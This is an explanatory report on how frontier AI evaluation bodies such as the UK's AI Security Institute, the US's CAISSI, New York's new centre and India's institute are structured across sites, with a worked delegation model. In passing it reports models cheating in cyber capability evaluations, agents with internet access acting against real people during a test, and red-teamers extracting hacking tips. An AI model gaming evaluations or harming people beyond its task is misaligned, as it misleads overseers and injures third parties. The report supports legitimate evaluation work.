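# How to Structure a Frontier AI Evaluation Body That Works from Several Sites

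## What is a frontier AI evaluation body, and why might it need several sites?

A frontier AI evaluation body is an organisation that tests the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which it did not build, and reports what it finds. Its staff look mostly for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or explaining how to make a biological weapon, and for weak safeguards, meaning refusals and filters that users can get around. The companies that train these systems, known as frontier developers, run their own tests before release, but they have a financial stake in the results, which an outside body should not have.

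Governments own some of these bodies. Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI, originally the AI Safety Institute) in November 2023, and the US Commerce Department runs a counterpart called CAISSI, which was called CAISI until autumn 2026. Private firms and non-profits do similar work. Evaluators may work in a capital city, near the developers, in someone else's laboratory or inside the company whose model they are testing, and someone has to decide how these sites will work together.

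### An evaluation from start to finish

The first step is to get access to the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand one over and depends on goodwill. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator with legal guarantees of access, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

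An agreement in principle to give evaluators access leaves open what that access involves. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what the evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It combines the first two into three levels.

| Level | What evaluators can do | What the developer tells them | When it might suit |
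|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Send queries and read the outputs | Minimal, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | Also see some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word, and train the model further on their own data | Substantial, such as the methods and sample sizes of the developer's own tests | A significant jump in capability |
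| AL3 ("white-box") | See and change the model's internal states, and retrain it towards goals they choose | Comprehensive, including full internal test reports | A step-change, or a release decision that hangs on the result |

Black-box access is the safest kind for a developer to grant, but the worst for showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Evaluators can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so an ability they fail to draw out looks the same as one that isn't there. According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), evaluators also need a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Otherwise they may measure the refusals instead of the ability. ExecutiveGov reports that developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

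Time is also a constraint. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues point out that AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Once access is agreed, the body chooses which risks to test for. AISI listed four areas in 2024: misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on people and society, systems that act on their own, and the strength of safeguards. Within an area, its staff write a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm, and use it to design the test. If they are worried about an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read as if one wrote them. AISI also wanted to decide in advance which scores would count as crossing a danger threshold, though in 2024 this was still an aim.

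Before the model arrives, AISI's teams draft the methods, the scoring rules and the outline of the final report, and reviewers approve them. The teams can then spend their short time with the model on testing.

The AI Security Institute described its tests in three tiers:

- Tier 1 is automated. Another AI model grades answers against an expert's rubric, or the tested model works as an agent, for instance hunting for a hidden "flag" on a target computer. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
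- Tier 2 follows when tier 1 turns up something worrying. People craft prompts and attacks by hand for another week or two.
- Tier 3 brings in full red-teaming, in which domain experts try to get harmful help out of the model. It can include an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. This can take several weeks.

By those figures, an access window of less than a week is too short to complete even tier 1 with its quality checks. Twenty business days is enough for the first two tiers and perhaps the start of the third.

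Judging the results is harder than collecting them. Evaluators need a baseline to compare scores with, which may be human experts, novices or an earlier model. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the evaluators didn't try hard enough to bring out its abilities. A high score can also mislead, because the model may have cheated. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is a good reason to read what a model did as well as count its successes.

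An evaluation body should tell the developer about a flaw before it tells the public. AISI's red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026. The team passes such findings to the company, which attempts a fix and reports back. AISI also works with Britain's national security agencies on the threats it finds.

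Publication comes last and is partial. techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, explained that AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and would publish selected results, with limits on proprietary and security-related material. AISI can still publish quickly. It released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

### Evaluating without regulating

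None of this turns an evaluation body's findings into rulings on whether a system is safe. The AI Security Institute wrote in November 2024 that its tests "are not 'government safety certificates'", and it thought the science too young for anyone to certify a system as safe.

An evaluation body can be useful without setting standards, licensing or enforcing rules, because it supplies evidence that the people doing those jobs need. Setting standards means deciding how to measure a risk or how much of it is tolerable. Licensing means deciding who may evaluate or which systems may be sold, and enforcing means fining a company or stopping a release.

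*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing rule-making, testing and oversight among separate institutions. An independent verification organisation is a private evaluator that a public authority licenses or designates. Its findings would be "evidence, not verdicts", and regulators, courts and insurers would decide what follows from them. Lawmakers and standards bodies would write the rules but do no testing. Another body would decide who qualifies as an evaluator and punish bad work. This separation is meant to avoid the conflict of interest that arises when one institution makes a rule and then checks compliance with it.

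Some existing institutions do more than evaluate models. The EU's AI Office can also apply sanctions, and CAISSI develops best practices alongside its testing. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop whose participants saw room for institutes to evaluate models, develop standards and coordinate outside testers. Leaving enforcement out involves a trade-off. A body that cannot punish companies probably gains access more easily, since they risk less by cooperating, but a company may still release a model in which the body has found a dangerous capability.

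### Four kinds of site

A site is any place where a body's evaluators work, and the word covers some very different arrangements.

A branch office belongs to the body, and its staff answer to headquarters, which has authority over the whole body. AISI announced a San Francisco branch in May 2024. A partner laboratory is a separate organization that does agreed work for the body. Scale AI's *first independent model evaluator for the USAISI* describes such a deal, in which a private company developed test methods with the US institute and offered to run them for developers.

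A member institute has its own government and legal basis, and joins others for shared work, as Kenya's AI Safety Institute did for a 2025 joint test of AI agents. The last kind is a team of outside evaluators inside a company, with nearly the same access as its staff. This arrangement is mostly new. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluations have given no access to developers' live internal systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not pledge to host such teams until September 2026.

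### Reasons to spread the work

The most ordinary reason to have several sites is recruitment. AISI opened its San Francisco office to be near the people it wanted to hire, after it had already drawn top researchers from large AI companies. It pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to join. Requiring recruits to move overseas as well would further reduce the number of candidates. Being close to developers also helps with the evaluations, because evaluators need regular technical talks with the people who know the model best, and London is eight hours ahead of California.

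Some evaluations need specialised facilities. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* claimed that only governments can run evaluations touching national security, because these draw on very sensitive knowledge. CAISI's 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for tests in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Similarly, a study of whether a model helps novices do hands-on biology work needs a laboratory with suitable biosafety controls.

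Languages matter because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2025 joint test, Kenyan researchers translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili and built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. A team in London could hire translators, but it would be less likely to know which scams people in Nairobi fall for.

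The importance of legal jurisdiction became clear in September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days, though British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (2026). A branch office in San Francisco would probably not have helped, because the request applied to the institute regardless of where its offices were. An American member institute would have kept its access, and a European one with a legal right to access might have too, although nobody has tested that right against this sort of pressure.

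The remaining reason for having several sites is that a second site can provide a second opinion. AISI and its US counterpart have tested several models together, including OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and Kimi K3 in 2026. Joint testing is useful, but two teams that share a test also share its mistakes, so two separate tests would be more informative.

The case for several sites is strongest where the work depends on a foreign legal right or a security clearance, because money and travel cannot provide either. Distance from developers or talent is a weaker reason, since money and travel could make up for it.

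### What extra sites cost

Each site needs its own tools, security and managers. Several sites also make more work for the developer, whose staff must set up access and answer questions for every team. Scale AI advertised a way to reduce this work by letting a developer test a model once and share the results with several institutes, but the institutes then lose a second opinion.

Sites can also test the same model honestly and get different results. Black-box results depend heavily on how evaluators try to elicit a capability. In 2026 work, the AI Security Institute found that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes its measured ability and how fast frontier capabilities appear to advance. A model could therefore look safer at one site only because that site set a smaller computing budget.

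Protecting secrets is a harder problem. Evaluators hold the developer's commercial information and their own methods for breaking safeguards, which would be useful to an attacker. AISI gives each main developer and each pre-release test a code name and restricts both to named lists of staff. Practice elsewhere seems looser. *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, published by Compare the Cloud, covers a study from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. The study found no standard procedure for ending an evaluator's access, so people who no longer need it may keep it indefinitely.

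Evaluators can also lose control of the model itself. AISI disclosed in August 2026 that AI agents with internet access had acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet controls and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its evaluations. A body with five such sites has to make those changes at each one, and it is only as safe as its least safe site.

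Decisions also take longer. If three sites must agree on a test plan and headquarters must then approve the report, waiting could take up two days of a one-week window.

### Owner, authority and place

Arguments about structure often run together three separate choices: who owns the body, where authority sits, and where the work is done.

How centralised an evaluation body is depends on who makes its decisions, regardless of who owns it or how many sites it has. A government testing office with laboratories in three cities is decentralised if each laboratory picks its own tests and publishes its own results, even if headquarters keeps the accounts. A private company with evaluators in the same three cities is centralised if its chief scientist chooses every test and signs every report. If the government bought the company and changed nothing else, the chief scientist would still decide everything.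 If the public office moved its three laboratories into one building and left them their powers, it would remain just as decentralised.

The Kenyan case shows that a country can contribute work to an exercise without having authority over it. Kenya's researchers wrote tasks, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. They distinguish authority over a test's design from control of the computers, funding and model access it needs. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, teams that had authority over the design but did not control these resources achieved partial independence at most.

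### Independent of whom?

An evaluation body is independent when neither the developers it tests nor the government of the day can dictate what it tests, what it concludes or whether it publishes. Adan and colleagues define independence as freedom from undue influence by developers and by whoever supplies the infrastructure. They add that evaluators must be able to run and repeat their tests, and to sustain their work over time. A public body's supplier is usually the government, so the definition at the start of this paragraph covers the government as well as developers.

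Protecting an evaluation body from developers does not also protect it from its government, or vice versa. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, which dealt with a financial tie to a developer but did not protect AISI from ministers. Kalkar and colleagues think disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are harder to spot and contain. A body may also need protection from a government other than its own, as the White House request showed.

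A body's formal independence, meaning the protection it gets from rules on appointment, removal, budget and publication, can differ from its actual independence, meaning how far it reaches and publishes findings without outside control in practice. The AI Security Institute is a directorate of a government department, so it has little formal independence from ministers. It has still published unwelcome findings about leading developers' models, but those developers are mostly American companies, so the findings are better evidence of its independence from industry than from the British government. Its report on its own runaway agents is somewhat better evidence of independence from government, because it embarrassed the institute itself.

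## How are existing evaluation bodies organised?

Most governments with a frontier AI evaluation body have put it inside an existing institution. Britain and the United States put theirs in a government department, the EU in a regulator, and South Korea and Singapore in research organisations. France, Canada and China linked several institutions. India and New York State have hub-and-spoke structures, in which a central unit sets the programme and separate institutions carry out parts of it.

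The structure doesn't determine who chooses the tests, who employs the testers or who approves the findings, and some of these governments haven't publicly settled those questions.

### Units inside a department or regulator

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and isn't a separate legal body. In October 2026 it counted over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Ian Hogarth is its chair. In September 2026 the government appointed Jade Leung as vice-chair and as security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI also has two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). It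 isn't clear which of these four people approves evaluation reports.

It's also unclear whether the San Francisco branch that AISI announced in 2024 still operates. The institute's homepage lists no offices at all.

CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, shares more of its work with other agencies than AISI does. In May 2026, when it was called CAISI, it was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

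MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* lists the tasks the department gave the centre in June 2025. Its staff were to write voluntary security guidelines with the rest of NIST, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and compare American systems with foreign ones. They were also to look for backdoors in foreign systems, and to develop and run tests with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

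Those agencies act somewhat like partner laboratories for CAISI, but partner laboratories usually work under contract, while the Defense and Energy Departments have their own secretaries and don't answer to Commerce. Evaluators from across the government may join the centre's tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that the centre convenes. The 2025 task list put the centre in charge of unclassified evaluations only. The centre's 2026 agreements with developers allow for classified testing, but it isn't clear whether its remit has grown or another agency leads that testing.

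Chris Fall became the centre's director in April 2026 and resigned three months later. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that his temporary replacement, Arvind Raman, already led the Commerce Department office that oversees the centre. Raman therefore both ran the centre and supervised it.

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, in the directorate-general for digital policy. In 2024 the Commission planned for it to have about 140 staff, including lawyers, policy officials and people who promote AI as well as those who assess dangerous models. Comparing that total with AISI's 100 technical staff therefore doesn't show which has the larger testing team.

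The EU's AI Act guarantees access to models and lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf. In 2025 the Commission invited contractors to bid for technical work on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Commission's AI Office could therefore end up at the centre of a network of partner laboratories, with its own officials deciding what to do about the results.

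### New York's statewide centre

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research is the newest of these bodies and probably the most scattered. Governor Kathy Hochul launched it on 10 November 2026 at Binghamton University, a campus of the State University of New York (SUNY). According to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), more than 80 scientists around the state will test the most advanced models and develop tools and standards for assessing them.

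The centre's leaders and computers are outside Binghamton. Its interim co-directors, Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, Columbia University's executive vice president for research, both work in New York City. Its computing power comes from Empire AI, a consortium of universities and research institutions with public and private funding. Governor Hochul's office announced in *Expanding Access to Academic Research* that the consortium's newest machine went online at the University at Buffalo in August 2026.

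The plan seems to have grown a lot during the year. When Hochul announced the centre in January, she talked about AI that serves the public good, "particularly in public sector applications", the student newspaper Pipe Dream reported. In June, Binghamton University's *AI Responsibility and Research* still described a research hub for the SUNY system that would recruit professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students to Binghamton. By November it was a statewide network that independently tested frontier models, under two directors from private universities.

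The co-directors presumably set the programme, but the state has named the fields in which the centre will recruit: the mathematical limits of AI, formal verification, systems that act on their own, hardware security, interpretability and alignment, and the use of AI in science and biosecurity. The centre will also work with DIGIT, the state's AI oversight office, when the state asks.

Morrisett told CBS News (*Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*) that he wants to adapt formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software behaves as specified, to stop AI agents from escaping their test environments. He also wants to understand new kinds of attack and the defences against them. Solving these research problems would help evaluators everywhere, but it is a different job from testing a particular model before a deadline. If 80 scientists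 prefer research to routine testing, the directors will need some way to get the testing done. It isn't public whether the directors can assign a test to a scientist at another university, or whether that scientist can refuse.

According to Binghamton University's *Fall Summit*, the centre planned a meeting for 12–14 November where researchers, government officials and industry partners would prepare for joint work. Many of the working arrangements may therefore not have existed at the launch.

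Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director* (2026) reports that the scientists will work from their home institutions, so most of them presumably stay on those institutions' payrolls. People whom Binghamton recruits for the centre would be Binghamton employees.

This gives the centre less control than AISI has over its staff. A director at Cornell Tech can't promote or dismiss a professor at another university, and can influence that professor mainly through money, computing time and access to interesting work. But the arrangement may be good for independence, because a professor with a permanent post has less to lose from an unwelcome finding than a civil servant does.

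New York has apparently not published a rule on who signs off findings. The scientists might publish under their own names, as academics normally do, or the co-directors might approve reports on the centre's behalf. The difference would matter to a developer or legislator reading a report. If any of the 80 scientists can publish independently, two of them could reach opposite conclusions about a model, and neither would be the centre's.

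The centre's computers come from a separate organisation, Empire AI, which has its own board. According to Empire AI, the board has 16 members, 14 of whom can vote, and the governor and legislature set its size and composition. The chair is Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, who also led the group of donors that gave the centre $30 million. Empire AI lists Wing, one of the centre's directors, as another board member.

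Bloomberg isn't a frontier developer, so its involvement doesn't raise the usual worry about companies influencing their own tests. Wing's seat may help the centre get computing time. But Adan and colleagues found that evaluators who didn't control their computing were only partly independent, and the centre's scientists will have to share Empire AI's machines with researchers in medicine, climate science and other fields.

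### What New York can test

New York's centre is also limited to studying what companies disclose publicly, as Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out. The state's RAISE Act will help a little. Large frontier developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027, and from then on they must publish their safety frameworks and information about their models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. However, these duties don't give the centre early access to models.

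The centre will therefore start testing a closed commercial model only when it is released to the public. Its scientists will have only black-box access, probably with the model's usual refusals in place. They can still find flaws that the developer missed, but only after people have started using the model.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the centre's scientists could inspect its internals, remove its refusals and retrain it without asking anybody. Empire AI's computers would be useful for that. These models also aren't far behind closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tests as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier.

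The centre could therefore test nearly current abilities in depth, at least in cyber security, but it couldn't tell New Yorkers whether a closed model due out next month is dangerous. A voluntary agreement with a developer would change that, and AISI has shown that such agreements can give an evaluation body a lot of access. But AISI started with the backing of a national government and strong links to the intelligence agencies, and a state university centre has less to offer a developer.

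### India's hub-and-spoke institute

India's government announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025. Under the plan in IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), universities, research institutes and private companies join a hub and take on projects. The hub is IndiaAI, a division of the electronics ministry that carries out the national AI programme.

IndiaAI sets the programme. It chooses the themes, publishes an open call and selects from the organisations that apply. Its first call produced eight projects. The second, which was open in January 2025, had five themes:

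- watermarking and labelling of AI-generated material
- ethical frameworks
- risk assessment and management
- tools for stress testing
- tools for detecting deepfakes

Applicants could be academic institutions, autonomous public bodies, research organisations, startups or larger companies. Since organisations apply, they presumably continue to employ their own scientists, but IndiaAI doesn't address this in its announcement or explain who signs off findings. The hub might review each project's results before release, or a university might publish them as it would any other research.

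A hub that selects projects, such as IndiaAI, has most of its power at the beginning, when it can turn down a weak proposal or leave a subject out of the call for proposals. Once a university has started work, the hub has less influence over how researchers run their experiments, unless the funding terms grant it more.

The five themes are also not closely related to frontier evaluation. Stress-testing tools come closest, but a team can build them without testing an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities. The themes fit the government's aim for the institute, which was research based on Indian data and suited to India's languages and social conditions. As a result, India's experience so far is more relevant to how to share out research projects than to how several laboratories should test one model together.

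Letting companies become spokes could also create a conflict of interest. A startup that sells deepfake detectors could win a project to develop deepfake detection tools, and its work might then influence how the government judges its competitors' products. The hub could have another institution check the results, but that would require a rule about sign-off, which India has not set.

### Existing institutions that work together

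France, Canada and China each avoided building a large new laboratory. This section describes their arrangements, and those of South Korea, Singapore and Japan below, as they were when they began in 2024 or 2025. Some details will have changed.

France's INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, began in January 2025 without a legal personality of its own. It brings together four public bodies:

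- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, a computer science research institute
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing
- PEReN, a government service that analyses digital platforms

The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise jointly steer INESIA. Each member brings skills that a new institute would need years to build. For instance, LNE already tested and certified products, and ANSSI knew how to handle secrets.

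The drawback is that the steering bodies don't have the same authority over every member. ANSSI already answers to the defence and security secretariat, whereas Inria has its own management and research priorities. A decision that binds ANSSI could therefore be only a request to Inria. INESIA's members keep their own legal status, as in a federation, but a true federation would also give the centre specified powers, such as deciding which of two conflicting results is right.

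Canada's AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in November 2024, belongs to the federal innovation department. It divides its research between two organisations. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that funds scientists at many universities, runs a programme of research that scientists propose. The National Research Council, a federal agency, works on projects the government directs.

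Dividing authority over research between CIFAR and the National Research Council is sensible. Academics can pursue ideas that officials wouldn't have thought of, and the government keeps some capacity for questions it needs answered soon. But neither body has to accept the other's conclusions, so the division leaves open what happens when both study the same model.

China's closest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its main role at first seemed to be representing Chinese institutions in discussions abroad, and it is doubtful whether it counts as an evaluation body. Some of its members test AI systems, but they did so before the association existed and don't need its permission.

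### Institutes inside another organisation

South Korea put its AI Safety Institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory. The AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district near Seoul, while ETRI's main campus is in Daejeon. The government planned for about 30 staff. Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI Safety Institute in May 2024.

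A host provides buildings, computers, a payroll and researchers who can start at once. But the institute's staff then answer to both the host, which employs them, and the government, which expects work from them. ETRI also develops its own AI, so an evaluator there might have to judge colleagues' work. This matters less while ETRI's models are well behind the frontier.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, has a similar arrangement with a different kind of host. Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the economy ministry, and the Cabinet Office and several other ministries help direct its work. Their involvement makes it easier to draw on different parts of the government, but also gives more people a reason to expect a say in the programme.

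### The bodies side by side

The table leaves out multi-year totals. A dash means that there is no reliable figure to compare.

| Body | Legal form | Host | Sites | Staff | Yearly budget | Can it compel access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Directorate of a ministry | Science department | London; San Francisco branch announced in 2024 | Over 100 technical staff (October 2026) | About £66 million (September 2026) | No |
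| CAISSI (US) | Unit of a government department | Commerce Department; within NIST in May 2026 | Works with other agencies | — | About $10 million (September 2026) | No |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Digital policy directorate-general | Brussels | About 140 planned, in all roles (2024) | — | Yes |
| New York's centre | University research centre | Binghamton University | Scientists' home institutions; computing at Buffalo | More than 80 participating scientists (November 2026) | — | No |
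| India's institute | Part of a government programme | IndiaAI | Partner institutions | — | — | No |
| INESIA (France) | Joint arrangement without legal personality | Two government steering bodies | Four member institutions | — | — | No |
| Canada's institute | Government programme | Innovation department | CIFAR's researchers and the National Research Council | — | — | No |
| South Korea's institute | Part of a public research institute | ETRI | Pangyo | About 30 planned (2024) | — | No |
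| Singapore's institute | University research centre | Nanyang Technological University | University campus | — | — | No |
| Japan's institute | Office within a public agency | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Tokyo | — | — | No |
| China's association | Network of institutions | Its members | Member institutions | — | — | No |

AISI's 100 staff are its own technical employees, while New York's 80 are scientists with other jobs, and it isn't public how much time they will give the centre. If each gave one day a week, the centre would have the equivalent of 16 full-time researchers.

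Both yearly budgets come from an opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight*, so they are best read as approximate. Since a pound is worth more than a dollar, AISI's budget is over six times CAISSI's. The gap in resources is probably smaller, because CAISSI can borrow evaluators from departments that pay them from their own budgets.

Most of the larger figures in the news are totals rather than yearly budgets. Mint also mentions £240 million that AISI received in 2025, which would last more than three and a half years at £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but the newspaper doesn't give the period the money covers, so the pledge could raise the yearly budget a lot or only a little.

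New York's centre started with $55 million, from the $30 million gift and a $25 million state investment (Governor Hochul's office, *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center*, 2026). The state has also promised operating support. Empire AI's $500 million isn't part of the centre's budget, because it pays for computing that many other researchers use. About $340 million of it is public and $160 million private (ABC Color, *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU*, 2026). Canada's government promised its institute C$50 million over five years.

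### Little experience of dividing authority

Few of these bodies have tested a division of authority among their own sites. A branch of AISI has no legal standing apart from the ministry, so headquarters can overrule it at any time. South Korea's and Singapore's institutes each work mainly from one place. India and France spread the work over several institutions but haven't made clear who makes the final decision on a finding. New York's centre is too new to have a record.

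A disagreement about a result would be a hard case. Suppose a scientist in Buffalo finds that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen, and a colleague in New York City tries other prompts and finds that it doesn't. They need to know who can order another test, who talks to the developer, and whether either of them may publish in the meantime. None of these bodies appears to have had such a dispute in public.

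The United States offers some evidence of what can go wrong when authority is split, although there it was split between departments rather than sites. In about April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. By October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, where they would report to the same two officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The White House stood to gain control from the move, so this explanation may be self-serving, but six months of shared management had evidently not settled who was in charge.

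## Which decisions should headquarters make, and which should sites make?

A site usually knows more than headquarters about the AI system it is evaluating, the developer's staff and the local job market. But it may also want something slightly different from what is best for the whole body. Its researchers might prefer interesting experiments to routine ones, or go easy on a company whose engineers they see every week. Whether the site should decide depends on how its extra knowledge compares with its bias, and on how much consistency across sites matters.

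### A worked example of delegation

Bengt Holmström, the economist behind *On The Theory of Delegation*, pioneered the study of this choice. A simple version needs only a little arithmetic.

Suppose a site has to decide how many days to spend red-teaming a new AI system. Headquarters knows the right number on average, but only the site's staff can see how far this case departs from that average. The departure has a variance of 9, so the right number is typically about three days away from the average. The staff enjoy red-teaming and always spend two days too many, which is their bias. The harm from a mistake is the square of the error in days, so being four days out is four times as bad as being two days out.

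If the site decides, it always overshoots by two days, and the loss is 4. If headquarters decides without asking, its best choice is the average, and the expected loss is 9. Headquarters should therefore delegate. In general, with squared losses, an uninformed headquarters should delegate when the square of the site's bias is smaller than the variance of what only the site knows. If the staff overshot by four days instead of two, the loss from delegating would be 16, and headquarters should choose the number itself despite knowing less.

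With a second site that has the same variance and bias, the total loss is 8 if headquarters delegates to both sites and 18 if it decides centrally. But results are harder to compare if the sites spend different amounts of time producing them, so we add a penalty of c times the squared difference between the two sites' decisions, where a larger c means consistency matters more. We assume that the sites ignore this penalty when they choose.

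Both sites overshoot by two days, so the difference between their decisions depends only on their local conditions. Those conditions are unrelated, so the squared difference averages 9 + 9 = 18, and delegation's total loss is 8 + 18c. Headquarters would give both sites the same number of days, so it incurs no penalty and its loss stays at 18. Delegation is better only if c is below 10/18, or about 0.56.

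That threshold depends on the sites' biases and on how correlated their local conditions are. If one site spends two days too many and the other two days too few, their biases add up, the squared difference averages 34, and delegation is better only if c is below about 0.29. If instead the local conditions have a correlation of 0.5, the squared difference averages 9 and the threshold rises to about 1.1, because sites in similar conditions make similar choices without being told to. When the conditions are unrelated, headquarters should always decide once c reaches 1, however much the sites know.

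### What if headquarters asks first?

A real headquarters would ask the sites what they know before choosing. The table shows the total expected loss for the two sites in the original example, with an extra column for a headquarters that is assumed to learn everything the sites know and then balance local fit against consistency.

| Weight on consistency (c) | Sites decide | Headquarters decides without asking | Headquarters decides with full information |
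|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 12.5 | 18 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 26 | 18 | 6 |

Full information is worth far more than choosing correctly between the other two columns. But a biased site has a reason to slant what it tells headquarters. For example, staff who want two extra days can describe the system as stranger than it is. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compares asking a better-informed agent for information with letting that agent decide. He finds that letting the agent decide is better as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to what headquarters doesn't know, and that keeping a veto usually makes headquarters worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

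The example also assumes that the sites don't talk to each other and don't care about consistency at all. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) drops both assumptions. In its model, two division managers each know their own local conditions and care more about their own division than about the other one. Either they talk to each other and then make their own decisions, or they both report to a headquarters that decides for them.

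A headquarters that wants consistency will move two sites' decisions closer together. A site manager who expects this exaggerates how much their site's needs differ, to offset the adjustment. The more consistency matters, the more headquarters adjusts the decisions and the more the manager exaggerates. But when two managers deal directly with each other, a mismatch that would hurt them both gives them more reason to listen and less reason to mislead.

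The paper's formulas give the size of this effect for a manager who puts three-quarters of the weight on his own division. If consistency counts for a quarter as much as local fit, he would like headquarters to believe that his conditions are about 13% more extreme than they are, and the other manager to believe that they are 114% more extreme. If consistency counts for four times as much as local fit, the figures are about 42% for headquarters and 57% for the other manager.

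Managers still report more truthfully to headquarters than to each other, but the difference shrinks as consistency becomes more important. Alonso and colleagues conclude that two similar divisions can do better by deciding for themselves even when consistency matters enormously, provided that their managers' interests are close enough. The need for consistency is therefore a weaker argument for central control than it appears from the 0.56 threshold.

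Their real-world example is General Motors in the 1920s. Alfred Sloan, its president, left the car divisions in charge of their own engineering but set up a committee where their engineers met and swapped ideas. The committee could make recommendations but had no authority over any division. An evaluation body could set up a similar committee for the people who run cyber tests at each site. Sites can also send people to review each other's work, as power stations do through the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body with several regional centres.

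Evaluators have one advantage over Sloan's managers in dealing with headquarters, because a site can send the transcripts and logs of its tests along with its opinion of them. Exaggerating is much harder when headquarters can read the transcripts, but a site can still influence the result somewhat by choosing which prompts to try.

### Will the sites still look hard?

So far we have assumed that a site gets its information without effort. In practice, its staff have to work to find out what an AI system can do, and how hard they work may depend on who will act on the answer.

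*Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2017) models this problem for banks. In the model, local supervisors inspect banks and pass on what they find to a central agency, which decides whether to step in. The local supervisors are more reluctant to step in than the agency is, perhaps because they would be blamed for closing a well-known local bank.

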